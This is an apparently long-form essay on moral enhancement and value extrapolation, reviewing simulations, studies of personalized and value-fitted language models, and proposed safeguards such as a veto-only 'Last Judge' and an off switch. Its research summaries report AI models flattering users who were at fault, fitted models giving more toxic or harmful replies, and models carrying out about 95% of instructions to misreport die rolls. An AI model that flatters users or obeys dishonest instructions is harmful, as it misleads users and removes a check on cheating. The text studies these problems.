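Some drugs already seem to affect trust and cooperation a little, and future ones might let people choose how much they care about others. In *Modeling the Social Dynamics of Moral Enhancement* (2017), Sandberg and Fabiano simulated a society in which everyone could make that choice.

The standard simulation has 100 agents. Each has a social value orientation, which consists of the weight *a* it gives to its own benefits and the weight *b* it gives to other agents' benefits. If an agent receives a benefit *S* and its partner receives *O*, its satisfaction is *aS* + *bO*. A selfish agent has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, a pure altruist has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, and a prosocial agent has *a* = *b* = 0.5. An agent with negative weights for both, which Sandberg and Fabiano call sadomasochistic, is most satisfied when both agents do badly.

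The simulation runs for 5,000 rounds. In each round, every agent plays ten two-person games with random partners, compares itself with others, and shifts its orientation towards that of an agent who seems to be doing better. There is also a 1% chance of a random change.

The population started with random orientations, played random games, and drifted towards either a state where nearly everyone was prosocial or one where nearly everyone was sadomasochistic. Both states are stable because everyone wants the same thing, so any two players can satisfy each other. Everyone in the sadomasochistic society is badly off but content, and would presumably approve of the drugs that made them that way.

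However, agents need actual benefits as well as satisfaction to survive. When Sandberg and Fabiano removed the 5% of agents with the lowest benefits and replaced them with typical humans, the sadomasochistic state almost always collapsed and only the prosocial one remained stable. When they removed only about 1%, the population was an unstable mixture of prosocial and sadistic agents. They think the realistic percentage is below 5% and quite possibly below 1%, which makes the result less reassuring. But if the only drugs available made people more prosocial or more selfish, the prosocial state held up well even when very few agents were removed.

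They also considered a single agent that, before changing its orientation, imagines how it would act with a different one and judges the results by its current orientation. A selfish agent among ordinary people finds that it would get more for itself if it cared about others, because it could then cooperate with them. An altruist finds that it would serve its altruistic aims better if it gave some weight to its own benefit. A prosocial agent has no reason to change. This suggests that moderate concern for others may survive even when people can choose their motives freely, but selfishness may not.

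A selfish agent becomes kinder only because it gains from cooperating, though, and the simulation doesn't include anyone so much cleverer than the rest that they don't need to cooperate. It also leaves out memory, reputation and rival groups. Sandberg and Fabiano warn that groups whose members cooperate closely tend to cooperate least with outsiders, and that an entirely peaceful population could be easy prey for cheats or hostile neighbours.

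### People who approve of their own malice

A selfish person may find that being kind benefits them, but someone who wants others to suffer for its own sake has less reason to change. David Althaus, who studies the risk of suffering on an enormous scale, argues that two sources of bad values are especially likely to survive long reflection. One is malevolence, meaning traits such as psychopathy, sadism and spite. The other is ideological fanaticism, which combines absolute certainty with hatred of outsiders and a ban on questioning the doctrine.

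Althaus accepts that some malevolent people dislike their urges and would get rid of them if they could, as Harriet would. Others see empathy as weakness. If they had centuries to improve themselves, they might remove what empathy they had left. A fanatic thinks doubt is wicked, so he may refuse to reflect on anything that could change his mind.

Althaus also thinks such people are more dangerous than selfish ones. A selfish person with advanced technology may not care whether others suffer, but altruists could offer them something in exchange for causing less suffering. Such a trade is much harder to make with someone who regards the suffering as a benefit.

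In a pilot survey, Althaus found that 22% of religious participants agreed, at least tentatively, that if there were no hell we should create one to punish sinners. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single pilot, it counts people who agreed only tentatively, and agreeing with a statement about hell has no consequences. It also can't show what anyone would think after reflection, which is what the claim is about. At most, it suggests that the wish to see people suffer for their sins is not limited to a few sadists. Jonathan Edwards, for example, was a respected theologian who expected the saints to watch hell without pity.

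Althaus thinks that some fanatics would give up their beliefs once a powerful AI had shown those beliefs to be false, but that others might decide that losing their faith was the greatest possible evil and tell the AI to make the world fit their beliefs instead. He guesses that there may be more than a 1% chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime will control a significant part of humanity's future and cause vast suffering indefinitely.

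Althaus treats malevolence and fanaticism together, but different procedures would probably fail to remove each. Many fanatical beliefs are about facts, such as what God commands. An idealization that gave the fanatic full information could correct these beliefs even against his will. But if an extrapolation let him choose what to read and whom to listen to, he could avoid correction forever. Full information might not reduce sadism at all, and a sadist who knew exactly how his victims felt might enjoy hurting them more.

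### How far apart would reflective people end up?

Most people are neither malevolent nor fanatical, but their values might still diverge as they reflected. Yudkowsky has long argued that an AI with almost the right values could still create a worthless future, because a small error in its values would become a huge one if it pursued its goals hard enough. In the essay *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith applies the same reasoning to people. If two people's values still differed slightly after ideal reflection, and either of them gained as much power as such an AI, the other would have similar reason to be afraid.

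Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's argument about AI therefore has to explain why humans are different. One answer is that people share a biology and would agree on nearly everything if they thought long enough. But if verdicts can depend on which case a person considers first, as they did for the philosophers who judged trolley problems, even two copies of the same person might come to disagree. Another answer is that small differences do much less damage than Yudkowsky supposes, perhaps because people also value compromise. But that would make both enhanced strangers and slightly misaligned AI less frightening.

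### More power and more chances

External restraints do much to keep people from doing harm. Persson and Savulescu note that hundreds of lives depend on pilots, doctors and chefs, and that laws and security measures discourage them from abusing their position. Someone much cleverer than the people who write and enforce the rules could get round these restraints more easily. Even if having power did not weaken their own reluctance to do harm, they would then have to rely on that reluctance to restrain them.

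A faster mind would also face temptation more often, with the same hesitations to restrain it. Suppose a woman is tempted to do something terrible 100 times in her life, with a 1 in 10,000 chance each time that her reluctance fails. The chance that she ever does it is about 1%. An emulation of her running a thousand times as fast might face 100,000 such temptations in the same period. If each carried the same independent risk, it would almost certainly give in at least once, though its character would be no worse than hers.

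The temptations probably wouldn't be independent. A blameless ordinary life doesn't show whether she would never give in, however many temptations she faced, or is less sure of herself than she appears and would find giving in easier each time after the first.

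## What happens when today's AI is fitted to one person's values?

In personalized alignment, developers fit an AI system to one user's values or preferences instead of a shared standard. They may train a model on the person's answers, give it a written profile, or let it keep notes from earlier conversations. No current AI system contains a complete model of someone's mind that it can make wiser and then consult. But experiments with AI models and their users can still show, on a small scale, what happens to a person's hesitations when a machine advises or acts for them.

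### Choices, statements and aspirations

A personalized system can follow what a person has chosen in the past, what they say they value, or the kind of person they hope to become. Most developers rely on choices and assume a system that satisfies people's preferences will also respect their values. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) reviews objections to this assumption. People sometimes choose under pressure or trade one value against another, and what they do often differs from what they say. In two experiments that Li cites, about half the participants chose in ways that didn't fit standard models of rational preference.

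Suppose Tomas, the bailiff who is ashamed of his pity, has often given families with small children an extra day to pack. Yet he says that a court order is a court order, and he hopes to become as tough as his colleagues. A system that followed his past choices would suggest the extra day, while one that followed his statements or hopes would tell him to evict the family on schedule. By contrast, the father who believes in racial equality but balks at his daughter's engagement shows prejudice in his conduct, while his stated beliefs and hopes oppose it.

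A record of how someone has acted is therefore the most likely place to find hesitations they can't justify, but it preserves the bad hesitations as well as the good ones.

### Fitting a model to a value profile

In *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) fitted models to stated values. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten values: achievement, benevolence, conformity, hedonism, power, security, self-direction, stimulation, tradition and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). A profile rates each value from 1 to 6.

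The researchers used 154 profiles. Fourteen were artificial extremes, in which one value or group of related values mattered greatly and the rest not at all. The other 140 came from real people in the European Social Survey whose ratings were closest to those extremes. For each profile, they trained a copy of Llama-2 7B, a small language model from 2023, to write arguments that suited the profile and then to predict how strongly someone with that profile would agree with statements about values.

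They then gave the models 3,000 sentence openings that tend to draw abusive continuations, and collected ten continuations of each. The original model produced at least one toxic continuation for 17.0% of the openings, compared with an average of 30.9% for the fitted models. Abusive training text can't easily explain the rise, because toxicity-scoring software rated none of the more than 8,000 training arguments as clearly toxic.

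The values may not explain all of the damage either. When the researchers described a profile to the original model and told it to play that person, the figure was 17.7%. This method matched the profiles less closely, so either the closer match or the training itself could have caused the damage. On a test of negative remarks about social groups, fitting the model to values raised the rate from 7.6% to 18.5%, but training the model to summarize conversations raised the rate to 22.4%. The increase also depended on the model. In a smaller test with newer models, the rate rose from 6.8% to 19.6% in Gemma-3 1B but only from 16.8% to 18.0% in the much larger Gemma-3 27B.

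Comparing the fitted models with one another is more informative, because they all had the same kind of training. Choi and colleagues gave the models harmful requests and looked at which values went with more harmful replies and which went with less harmful ones.

| Value | More harmful replies about | Less harmful replies about |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Hate speech, discrimination | Deception, physical violence, terrorism, privacy violations |
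| Hedonism | Sexual content, child abuse, physical harm, political campaigning | |
| Universalism | Deception, political campaigning | |
| Stimulation | Discrimination | Illegal activity |
| Self-direction | Sexual content | |
| Conformity | Political campaigning | |
| Achievement | | Hate speech, sexual content |
| Security | | Financial advice |

Some of these links, such as the one between hedonism and breaking rules, resemble findings about people, but others don't. Survey research has associated valuing power with more violence, but the models fitted to power were less willing to help with violence. Choi and colleagues noticed that the training arguments about power often said that violence must be prevented. The models had learned how people argue when they appeal to power, which may be very different from how people who want power behave.

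The link between universalism and deception is harder to explain. Choi and colleagues tentatively suggest that these models helped with deception because it seemed to serve a greater good. Mara came to lie to her donors for the same reason.

To check that the values mattered, the researchers told some models to disregard them. Models fitted to universalism averaged 3.43 for harmfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, when asked to help with deception. Their average fell to 2.69 when they were told to disregard universalism, and to 2.91 when they were told to be safe. But the original model had scored 3.51, so fitting it to universalism hadn't made it more harmful on these requests. Fitting didn't make the model more harmful on the two other kinds of request tested this way either, although the researchers had picked all three for their strong links to a value. Whether fitting a model to someone's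 values makes it more harmful seems to depend a lot on the test.

None of these tests measured hesitation. The closest value in Schwartz's list is conformity, which includes restraint from upsetting or harming others, but a single rating can't show which acts a person would balk at. Two women could rate all ten values the same even if only one of them could bring herself to humiliate a colleague, and the same fitted model would represent both.

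### Values that drop out of the reply

A model can also name a value and then ignore it. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) measured how often this happens, using the values that models endorsed when asked rather than a user's. Its test, VALDI, contains 4,941 dilemmas on which someone might want advice. For each dilemma, a model marked each of Schwartz's values as one to encourage, discourage or treat neutrally. It then wrote one reply immediately and another after four steps of written reasoning. Other models judged which values each text supported.

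The researchers scored the match between stated values and replies from 0 to 1. Random answers would score about 0.3. These are the results for 500 of the dilemmas:

| Model | Immediate reply | Reply after reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | −0.038 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | −0.045 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | −0.043 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | +0.021 |

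Reasoning made the match worse in three of the four models. Rakshit and colleagues call this pseudo-deliberation, meaning reasoning that looks principled but doesn't make the reply match the principles.

The drop was small, though. The researchers also scored each reply on each value, with +1 for encouraging it, 0 for neutrality and −1 for discouraging it, and measured how far these scores were from the person's stated values. Over all ten values, GPT-4o's replies differed by an average of about 3.4 steps without reasoning and 3.6 with it. Gemini-3-Flash, the newest of the four models, improved with reasoning, so the problem may not persist in later models.

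GPT-4o's reasoning often mentioned stimulation, power and achievement, but its replies took no position on them. Security and universalism were more likely to carry over into the replies. Rakshit and colleagues suspect that training models to give socially acceptable answers filters out the more self-interested values. If so, a lower score isn't always a bad sign, because considering a user's wish for power and then leaving it out of the advice may be good deliberation.

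The researchers found that correcting GPT-4o's reasoning barely helped, but checking and rewriting the finished reply raised its match with the person's stated values from 0.451 to as much as 0.577. Rewriting replies this way makes sense if the stated values are the ones to trust. Huckleberry Finn's answer to the two slave hunters contradicted what he believed about property and honesty, so he would have done badly on a test like VALDI, and rewriting his answer to match those beliefs would have given Jim away.

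### Flattery and making amends

People often give an advisor a version of events in which they did nothing wrong. An AI system that agrees too readily, or flatters its users, is called sycophantic. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test for systems that remember their users, includes a category for excessive agreement about values, in which a user makes an exaggerated claim that invites the system to agree.

Personalization can encourage flattery, but it doesn't have to. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that some models agreed more with users when given a memory profile of them, while others didn't. It also points out that an advisor can take account of someone's self-image and still offer criticism. Most of the flattery isn't tailored to the user. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), only 5.5% of the cases were specific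 to a few user profiles, while the majority occurred with most of the profiles. Having a profile seems to make a model more agreeable in general. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a way to test this by asking a model the same question with the user's profile, with no profile, and with the profile of someone as different as possible.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied what flattery does to the user. They measured one kind of hesitation, the doubt that leads people to wonder whether they were wrong and to apologize. They first showed that flattery is common. On average, 11 AI models endorsed people's actions 49% more often than other people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of quarrels where members of an online forum had agreed the writer was to blame.

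In two experiments, participants imagined being the person at fault in such a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In a third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a flattering or critical AI. Those who received flattery were more convinced that they were right. They were also less willing to apologize or change their behaviour, by 28% and 21% in the first two experiments and by 10% in the third. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Neither the warmth of the reply's tone nor whether people thought a human had written it made a significant difference.

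These experiments had no neutral group, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. So the results could mean that flattery weakens guilt, that criticism strengthens it, or both. The experiments also measured only what people intended and wrote, and someone who plans to apologize may never do so.

Cheng and Lee then worked with other researchers on a follow-up, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), that did include a neutral AI. In a three-week study of 1,364 people, most participants discussed personal matters every other day with an AI that flattered them, stayed neutral or challenged them. The flattered group felt more understood than the neutral group, but they were no more certain of their views and no less intellectually humble. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one flattering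 conversation about a conflict didn't make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's point of view less, than a neutral conversation did. So criticism may account for a good part of the difference Cheng and colleagues found, although the questions in the two studies differed.

Flattery from an AI may make people less likely to turn to others who could raise doubts. A friend who knows both sides of a quarrel, for example, can raise doubts that the person would never have alone. After one flattering conversation, participants were more likely to feel that they had talked about the problem enough, and they expected that making a friend or relative understand would take more effort. After three weeks, they were nearly as inclined to ask the AI for advice as to ask the people close to them. These effects were small, and the flattered group spent as much time with other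 people as the neutral group did.

The same research shows how much it matters whether a system follows what people say they want or what they choose. People told Ibrahim and colleagues that emotional support and validation were much less important to them from an AI than from someone close to them. But when 500 other people tried all three kinds of AI, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one.

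### Letting a machine do the cheating

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) measured people's reluctance to be openly dishonest. Participants watched ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they saw. Some reported the numbers themselves, and others instructed a simple program to report them.

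| Who reported | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each number | About 95% |
| A program following rules | Chose which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Picked honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest examples | About 50% |
| A program given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

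The researchers assigned people to these groups at random, so honest people weren't more likely to end up reporting for themselves. They counted people who used the dial as honest only if they turned it all the way to accuracy, which may exaggerate the last result. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the size of the reported numbers instead.

Köbis and colleagues think that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as cheats. Entering a six after rolling a two requires a specific lie, but a person who turns a dial towards profit can leave the false report to the machine. Similarly, people recoil from performing pretend violence, but they would probably feel little when pressing a button.

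It also complicates the idea of learning a person's values from their choices. An AI that learned from the entered numbers would infer that nearly everyone objects to cheating for a few cents, while one that learned from the dial would infer that hardly anyone does. Both sets are real choices made by similar people.

The experiments also tested whether people would follow instructions to cheat. Participants writing instructions in ordinary language asked for no more cheating from machines than from humans in the die game, and only slightly more in a second game about tax. But the human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 95% of such instructions in the die game and 60% in the tax game. The most effective way to stop them was to add an explicit ban on misreporting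 to the end of the user's instructions, which worked better than general reminders about honesty. Someone who gives a dishonest task to such a model instead of a person no longer has another person who might refuse, even if their own conscience is no weaker than before.

Delegation can also improve behaviour, as *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports for a game where everyone risks a loss unless the group contributes enough. But the benefit may not last. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show how a technology that helps people cooperate could increase cooperation at first but make cooperative preferences rarer over time, until fewer people wanted the technology. This is a theoretical possibility that no experiment has yet tested over the generations it would take.

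### Advisors that reason with the user

An AI advisor could also question its users instead of agreeing with or obeying them. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) proposes an advisor that keeps two models of its user, one of the person as they are and one of the person they aspire to be. Its advice is meant to move the user from the first toward the second. This resembles the part of Yudkowsky's proposal in which people become more like the people they wished they were, except that the real person takes part throughout.

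Suppose a lapsed vegetarian asks her AI advisor whether she should eat the meat her host has cooked. The advisor reminds her that she hopes to give up meat, and she replies that this isn't who she is. The advisor may have misunderstood her from the start, she may have changed her mind, or she may still hold the value and be making excuses because it is hard to live by.

If the advisor accepts whatever she says about herself today, it will indulge her excuses. Lang calls this chasing the horizon. If it holds her to the values she started with, which Lang calls dropping anchor, it may tie her to a self she has outgrown. The Anchoring Problem is the difficulty of choosing between these two approaches.

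An advisor could also change her values without her taking any real part in the decision, a danger Lang calls value hijacking. People often treat machines as more authoritative than they are. If the advisor told her that she had never really cared about animals, she might believe it and start to live accordingly.

Lang proposes to address both problems by having the advisor and the user reason together. The advisor might ask the user what she felt when it reminded her of her plan, why the plan now seems too demanding, and whether she has met similar demands before. It would point out gaps between what she says, what she hopes for and what she does. She could also question its claims, and it would have to explain them. A sudden, major change of values would need a better explanation than a small one, and if the evidence remained unclear, the advisor would not change its models. The philosopher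 Matthieu Queloz has objected that a personalized system tries to predict something that the person has to decide. Lang agrees that the decision must stay with the user and thinks it does when she and the advisor reason together.

This approach would probably help with excuses, but it could harm someone like Huck. Lang suggests that the advisor should normally support the outlook a person endorses after deliberation, and should treat a feeling of having betrayed one's principles as a sign of weakness of will. Huck endorses returning Jim and feels terrible about not doing it. Lang mentions Huck as an exception, and allows that a feeling a person rejects may be the start of a better value. But the advisor would have to discover this by asking for reasons, which favours whatever the person can defend, and all the reasons Huck can think of support turning Jim in.

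The approach also relies on the user having decent aspirations. Lang imagines a sincere eugenicist whose advisor helps him become a more effective one. Lang replies that developers could exclude views far outside accepted moral opinion, as they do with many requests today, and that bad values may be less likely to survive close self-examination. That might be true of a vain person who has never thought about his vanity, but the values of Althaus's fanatics and sadists might survive it. Lang makes a philosophical case for these advisors and doesn't test one on users.

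### Can talking to an AI create useful doubt?

There is some evidence that AI can make people question themselves. A 2024 article by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, cited by Cheng and colleagues, reports that conversations with AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Such beliefs are largely errors of fact, which an AI can answer with evidence, so they are more like a mistake about what is in a bottle than like a grudge.

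The critical AI in Cheng and colleagues' experiments comes closer to correcting a moral error, since people admitted fault more often after talking to it. In the imagined quarrels, the forum had already judged them at fault. But in the real quarrels, the AI had only one side of the story, and it may have created doubt in people who had done nothing wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that people were less certain of their views after talking to an AI that challenged them than after one that flattered them. Being less certain is an improvement only if the person was wrong or overconfident.

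### From a conversation to a whole person

None of these systems gave users the knowledge or reasoning ability that an idealized person is supposed to have. Flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, whereas an advisor with full information would know exactly how the other person felt. The experiments on flattery are therefore weak evidence against this kind of idealization. They are more relevant to an extrapolation in which someone spends years thinking with the help of a machine that learns what they like to hear.

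The people in Ibrahim and colleagues' study didn't become steadily more certain of their views over three weeks. But the AI started afresh in each conversation, so it couldn't learn which arguments a particular user found hardest to resist.

The cheating experiments raise a problem that more knowledge might not solve. Participants in every group could easily see how to earn more money, but having to enter the false number themselves seemed to restrain many of them. An AI that worked out only a person's considered goals could miss this kind of restraint, and the machine that carried out those goals might have none of its own. The most anyone could earn was 60 cents, and people may be far more careful when a life is at stake. Still, Fred might be willing to turn a dial towards a life without Steve even if he could not stab him or ask anyone else to do it.

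## Which safeguards would keep good doubts without keeping prejudices?

The people who build a machine with such a dial could try to give some weight to Fred's reluctance to use a knife. But prejudiced people are often reluctant too, so a rule that gives weight to reluctance may protect their prejudices. A good safeguard would have to preserve doubts like Fred's without also preserving prejudices.

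One test of a safeguard is whether it would keep a hesitation like Huckleberry Finn's. Suppose an AI works out that a more consistent Huck would turn Jim in, because Huck believes that helping a slave escape is stealing and can't think of any argument against that belief. The safeguard should stop the AI from acting on this conclusion.

The safeguard should also stop old prejudices from blocking moral progress. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. He imagines observers from 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Some would recoil from interracial marriage, and would be horrified that federal law had imposed on every state what they saw as a few white people's opinion that black people were people. The safeguard should not let these observers keep slavery or forbid interracial marriage.

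A safeguard that ignored every unexplained feeling would fail Huck, and one that obeyed every such feeling would give the observer a veto.

### Giving "no" more force than "yes"

Yudkowsky wanted an AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring about one particular future. He thought an imagined future self's demands should quickly lose force as that self becomes more remote from the present person, while its warnings should lose force more slowly. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves will value cheesecake enormously. He thought this might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

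Requiring less confidence to heed a warning than to obey a demand makes sense if acting wrongly does more harm than failing to act. For example, an AI should heed a warning that has a 20% chance of being right if ignoring a correct warning would do more than four times as much harm as heeding a mistaken one. It should be 95% sure a demand is right before obeying it if obeying a mistaken demand would do 19 times as much harm as refusing a correct one. But if people are already suffering while the AI waits, refusing a correct demand may do more harm than obeying a mistaken one.

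The rule adds weight to the objections of later selves, so it could save Jim if a wiser Huck would look back on the betrayal with horror. But if the extrapolation has already removed Huck's affection for Jim, the wiser Huck won't object. The observer from 1800 gets no veto under this rule, because later selves might well object to slavery. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to look for present practices that we will one day see as crimes. His possible examples were keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school.

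The AI's designers would have to decide what counts as preventing something, and a person with bad values could take advantage of this. A slaveholder could describe abolition as an intrusion that the AI should prevent. The Fred who approves of his hatred could present his wish to kill Steve as a warning not to let Steve keep hurting people.

Two days after writing these rules, Yudkowsky decided they might be too cautious for the AI's starting design. If every large change needs wide agreement, people may be stuck with the programmers' first attempt, including its mistakes. A rule that requires compromise is also very hard to remove if removing it requires compromise too.

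### Going no further than the person would accept

Another safeguard is to let the person as they are now decide. The AI would explain what their improved self wants and act only if they readily agreed. Yudkowsky set this limit for people who want to help their friends, with exceptions for cases such as parents and children.

This limit fails in Huck's case, though, because he would agree at once that a more consistent Huck would turn Jim in. In the novel, he sets off in his canoe to do it. The limit would protect Jim only if the AI also considered what Huck can bring himself to do. It would also protect the prejudice of the observer from 1800, because no short explanation would reconcile him to interracial marriage. Someone who enjoys being cruel could likewise keep his cruelty by rejecting every argument for giving it up.

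Yudkowsky asked how far an AI should extrapolate people's values, and looked for advice that he and his enemies could both accept. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were building a powerful AI and sincerely feared making a mistake. They would want an atheist like him to look beyond his present opinions, and he would want the same of them. He thought both sides could agree to extrapolate to a medium distance, which includes conclusions that would seem obvious after a long education. Neither side would know whether to go further, so they would leave that decision to their medium-distance selves. He could imagine handing the world over to a volition that nobody today could understand, but only if he understood the reason for doing so.

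A medium distance would give the observer from 1800 time to lose his disgust, but it would also give Mara, the fundraiser who came to see honesty as a mere habit, time to lose her objection to lying. Changing the distance makes the result better on one test and worse on the other, because distance measures how far a person's values have moved, not whether they have improved.

### A judge who can only stop things

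Yudkowsky also considered letting someone look at the outcome before the AI acts. This Last Judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, could approve the outcome or stop it, but couldn't ask for changes.

Huck would do well in this job. If he saw a future with Jim in chains, he would probably feel sick and return 0, without having to give a reason. But the observer from 1800 could do the same, and then the America of 2000 would never exist. Choosing a broad-minded judge might not help, because someone could be broad-minded by the standards of 1800 and still find interracial marriage disgusting. When Yudkowsky imagined the al-Qaeda programmers checking their own AI's future, he hoped they wouldn't discover that everyone ended up an atheist. But if the programmers hide whatever might shock the judge, they take over much of the judge's power.

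Some outcomes would be hard for anyone to judge. A six-month-old baby has no wish to become an adult, so an AI that extrapolated babies individually might turn them into strange, brilliant beings who never became human in the usual sense. The judge would see weeping parents and wise-sounding arguments that the babies had every right to go their own way. Yudkowsky didn't expect to answer ten such questions correctly.

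A judge who can only veto outcomes could still steer the future if the programmers kept offering new ones. If the Fred who approves of his hatred were the judge, he could reject every outcome until he saw a future without Steve. Yudkowsky would therefore allow about three attempts. Choosing among three outcomes gives a judge log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future, compared with 4 bits for sixteen outcomes.

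Arbital gives another reason to limit the attempts. If a project needed a dozen, the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden. Suppose that only 10% of designs are good, and that the judge approves every good one but misses 10% of the bad ones. If the attempts are independent, these are the chances of each result:

| Attempts allowed | A good design goes ahead | A bad design goes ahead | Nothing goes ahead |
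|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| 3 | 25% | 22% | 53% |
| No limit | 53% | 47% | 0% |

The judge is equally careful each time, but every new attempt is another chance to miss something.

If a judge is narrow-minded, an improved version of that person could be given the off switch instead. Thomas Cederborg, in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, warns against relying on this because the switch might not work, or reckless people who were sure of their AI's goal might remove it. Even sensible people might disable a switch that kept stopping the launch if they thought it was faulty and a rival was about to launch something worse.

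The improved judge might also allow a disaster. In Cederborg's example, the designers misunderstand what a human mind is, so their procedure produces a judge who isn't human. The judge understands this and dislikes the planned outcome, but is even more uncomfortable interfering with a human project, so it lets the plan go ahead. The designers could require the judge to approve of the procedure that produced it, but this might make things worse. If the same mistake affects both the judge and the AI's goal, the requirement would exclude the judges most likely to notice the mistake.

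Cederborg doesn't reject the idea of a judge, and compares it to a seat belt, which makes a sensible driver safer but is dangerous if the driver believes it prevents every injury.

### Acting on more than one moral view

A person can give a doubt some weight in a decision without letting it rule out an option. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord ask how people should act if they know the relevant facts but aren't sure which moral view is correct.

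In one of their examples, a doctor called Susan has one vial of medicine and two dying patients, a woman and a chimpanzee. The medicine would cure the chimpanzee completely but leave the woman with a disability. Susan is sure that she should produce as much welfare as possible. She thinks a chimpanzee's welfare is equally likely to matter as much as a human's or not at all. The table shows the welfare each choice would produce on each view, with the average in the last column.

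| Susan's choice | If only human welfare matters | If both matter equally | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it all to the woman | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split it | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| Give it all to the chimpanzee | 0 | 100 | 50 |

MacAskill and colleagues defend maximizing expected choiceworthiness as the default rule. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for it. Its expected choiceworthiness is the average across moral views, weighted by how likely the person thinks each view is to be true. By this rule Susan should split the medicine, even though both views imply that splitting it is slightly wrong.

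They add that if Susan could pay $5 for a letter from a future self who had thought at length about chimpanzees, she should buy it before deciding. The letter would work like a modest ideal advisor, giving her the future self's reasons but leaving the decision to her.

The same rule could help Huck. Suppose hiding Jim does 10 units of wrong if it is theft, and turning him in does 200 units of wrong if Jim has a right to be free. The expected wrong of each choice depends on how sure Huck is that hiding Jim is theft.

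| How sure Huck is that it is theft | Expected wrong if he turns Jim in | Expected wrong if he hides Jim | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 4 | 9.8 | Turn him in |
| 70% | 60 | 7 | Hide him |

Huck should hide Jim if he thinks there is more than about a 5% chance that Jim has a right to be free. He might say he is 98% sure that Jim has no such right. But MacAskill and colleagues cite research in which people who said they were 98% certain were wrong about 30% of the time. Researchers could check the answers to those questions, but MacAskill and colleagues expect people to be overconfident about ethics too. If Huck made a similar allowance for error, he would hide Jim.

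But it has never occurred to Huck that Jim might have such a right. If an AI asked him which moral views he found plausible, he would mention only the one he grew up with. To help him, the AI would have to treat his sick feeling as evidence for a view he can't state.

The observer from 1800 could use the rule to overcome his disgust. If he is unsure that interracial marriage is wrong, he can consider how badly he would be treating the couple if he forbade it and was mistaken. But suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance that such marriages will bring God's punishment on the whole country, and counts that as 10,000 units of wrong. Allowing the marriage then has an expected wrong of 1,000. If he thinks forbidding it could wrong the couple by at most 200 units, under the rule he would forbid it. A fanatic could similarly justify almost anything by claiming that the stakes are enormous, and a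 callous man could give his victims' interests no weight.

The rule also requires comparing how seriously wrong an act is on different moral views, which is sometimes impossible. MacAskill and colleagues depart from the rule when the average isn't well defined.

### Refusing an argument you cannot fault

Huck might also do better to distrust arguments. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, defends people who admit that they can't answer an argument but refuse to believe its conclusion. When Alexander was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's eccentric theories of ancient history and thought they were obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed just as obviously correct, and so did the replies to the rebuttals. Other eccentric writers were nearly as convincing, but their theories contradicted one another. He concluded that he couldn't judge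 arguments about ancient history and decided to trust the professors.

His reasoning follows from Bayes' rule for weighing evidence. Suppose a strange theory has a 1% chance of being true. If a person finds 90% of true theories convincing but also 90% of false ones, the chance is still 1% after they are convinced. If an expert finds 90% of true theories convincing but only 10% of false ones, the chance rises to about 8% after the expert is convinced.

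Alexander calls the habit of refusing such arguments a useful "social safety valve" because it stops swindlers and extremists from talking ordinary people into anything. Its drawback is that only people without the habit can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong.

A law student who read the essay gave an example of a refusal that turned out well. In *Buck v. Bell*, the US Supreme Court upheld a state law allowing forced sterilization. Many educated people found the arguments for such laws convincing. Pierce Butler, whom the student considered wrong about everything else, was the only justice to dissent, and he gave no reasons. He may have dissented because of his Catholicism, stubbornness or something else.

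But people who distrust strange conclusions usually keep the beliefs they grew up with. In Huck's town, the strange conclusion was that Jim should go free, so the habit would have supported turning him in. The observer from 1800 would use it to dismiss every argument for racial equality.

A narrower habit would be better, in which people refuse to start harming someone even if they can't fault the argument for doing so, but let arguments persuade them to stop. Huck would then refuse to turn Jim in, however good the argument that Jim is someone's property seemed, and the observer could be persuaded to leave the couple alone. This habit would still fail when someone needs to do harm to prevent worse harm, as when a doctor has to keep an infectious patient in quarantine. A slaveholder could also use it to reject arguments for abolition by insisting that abolition harms him.

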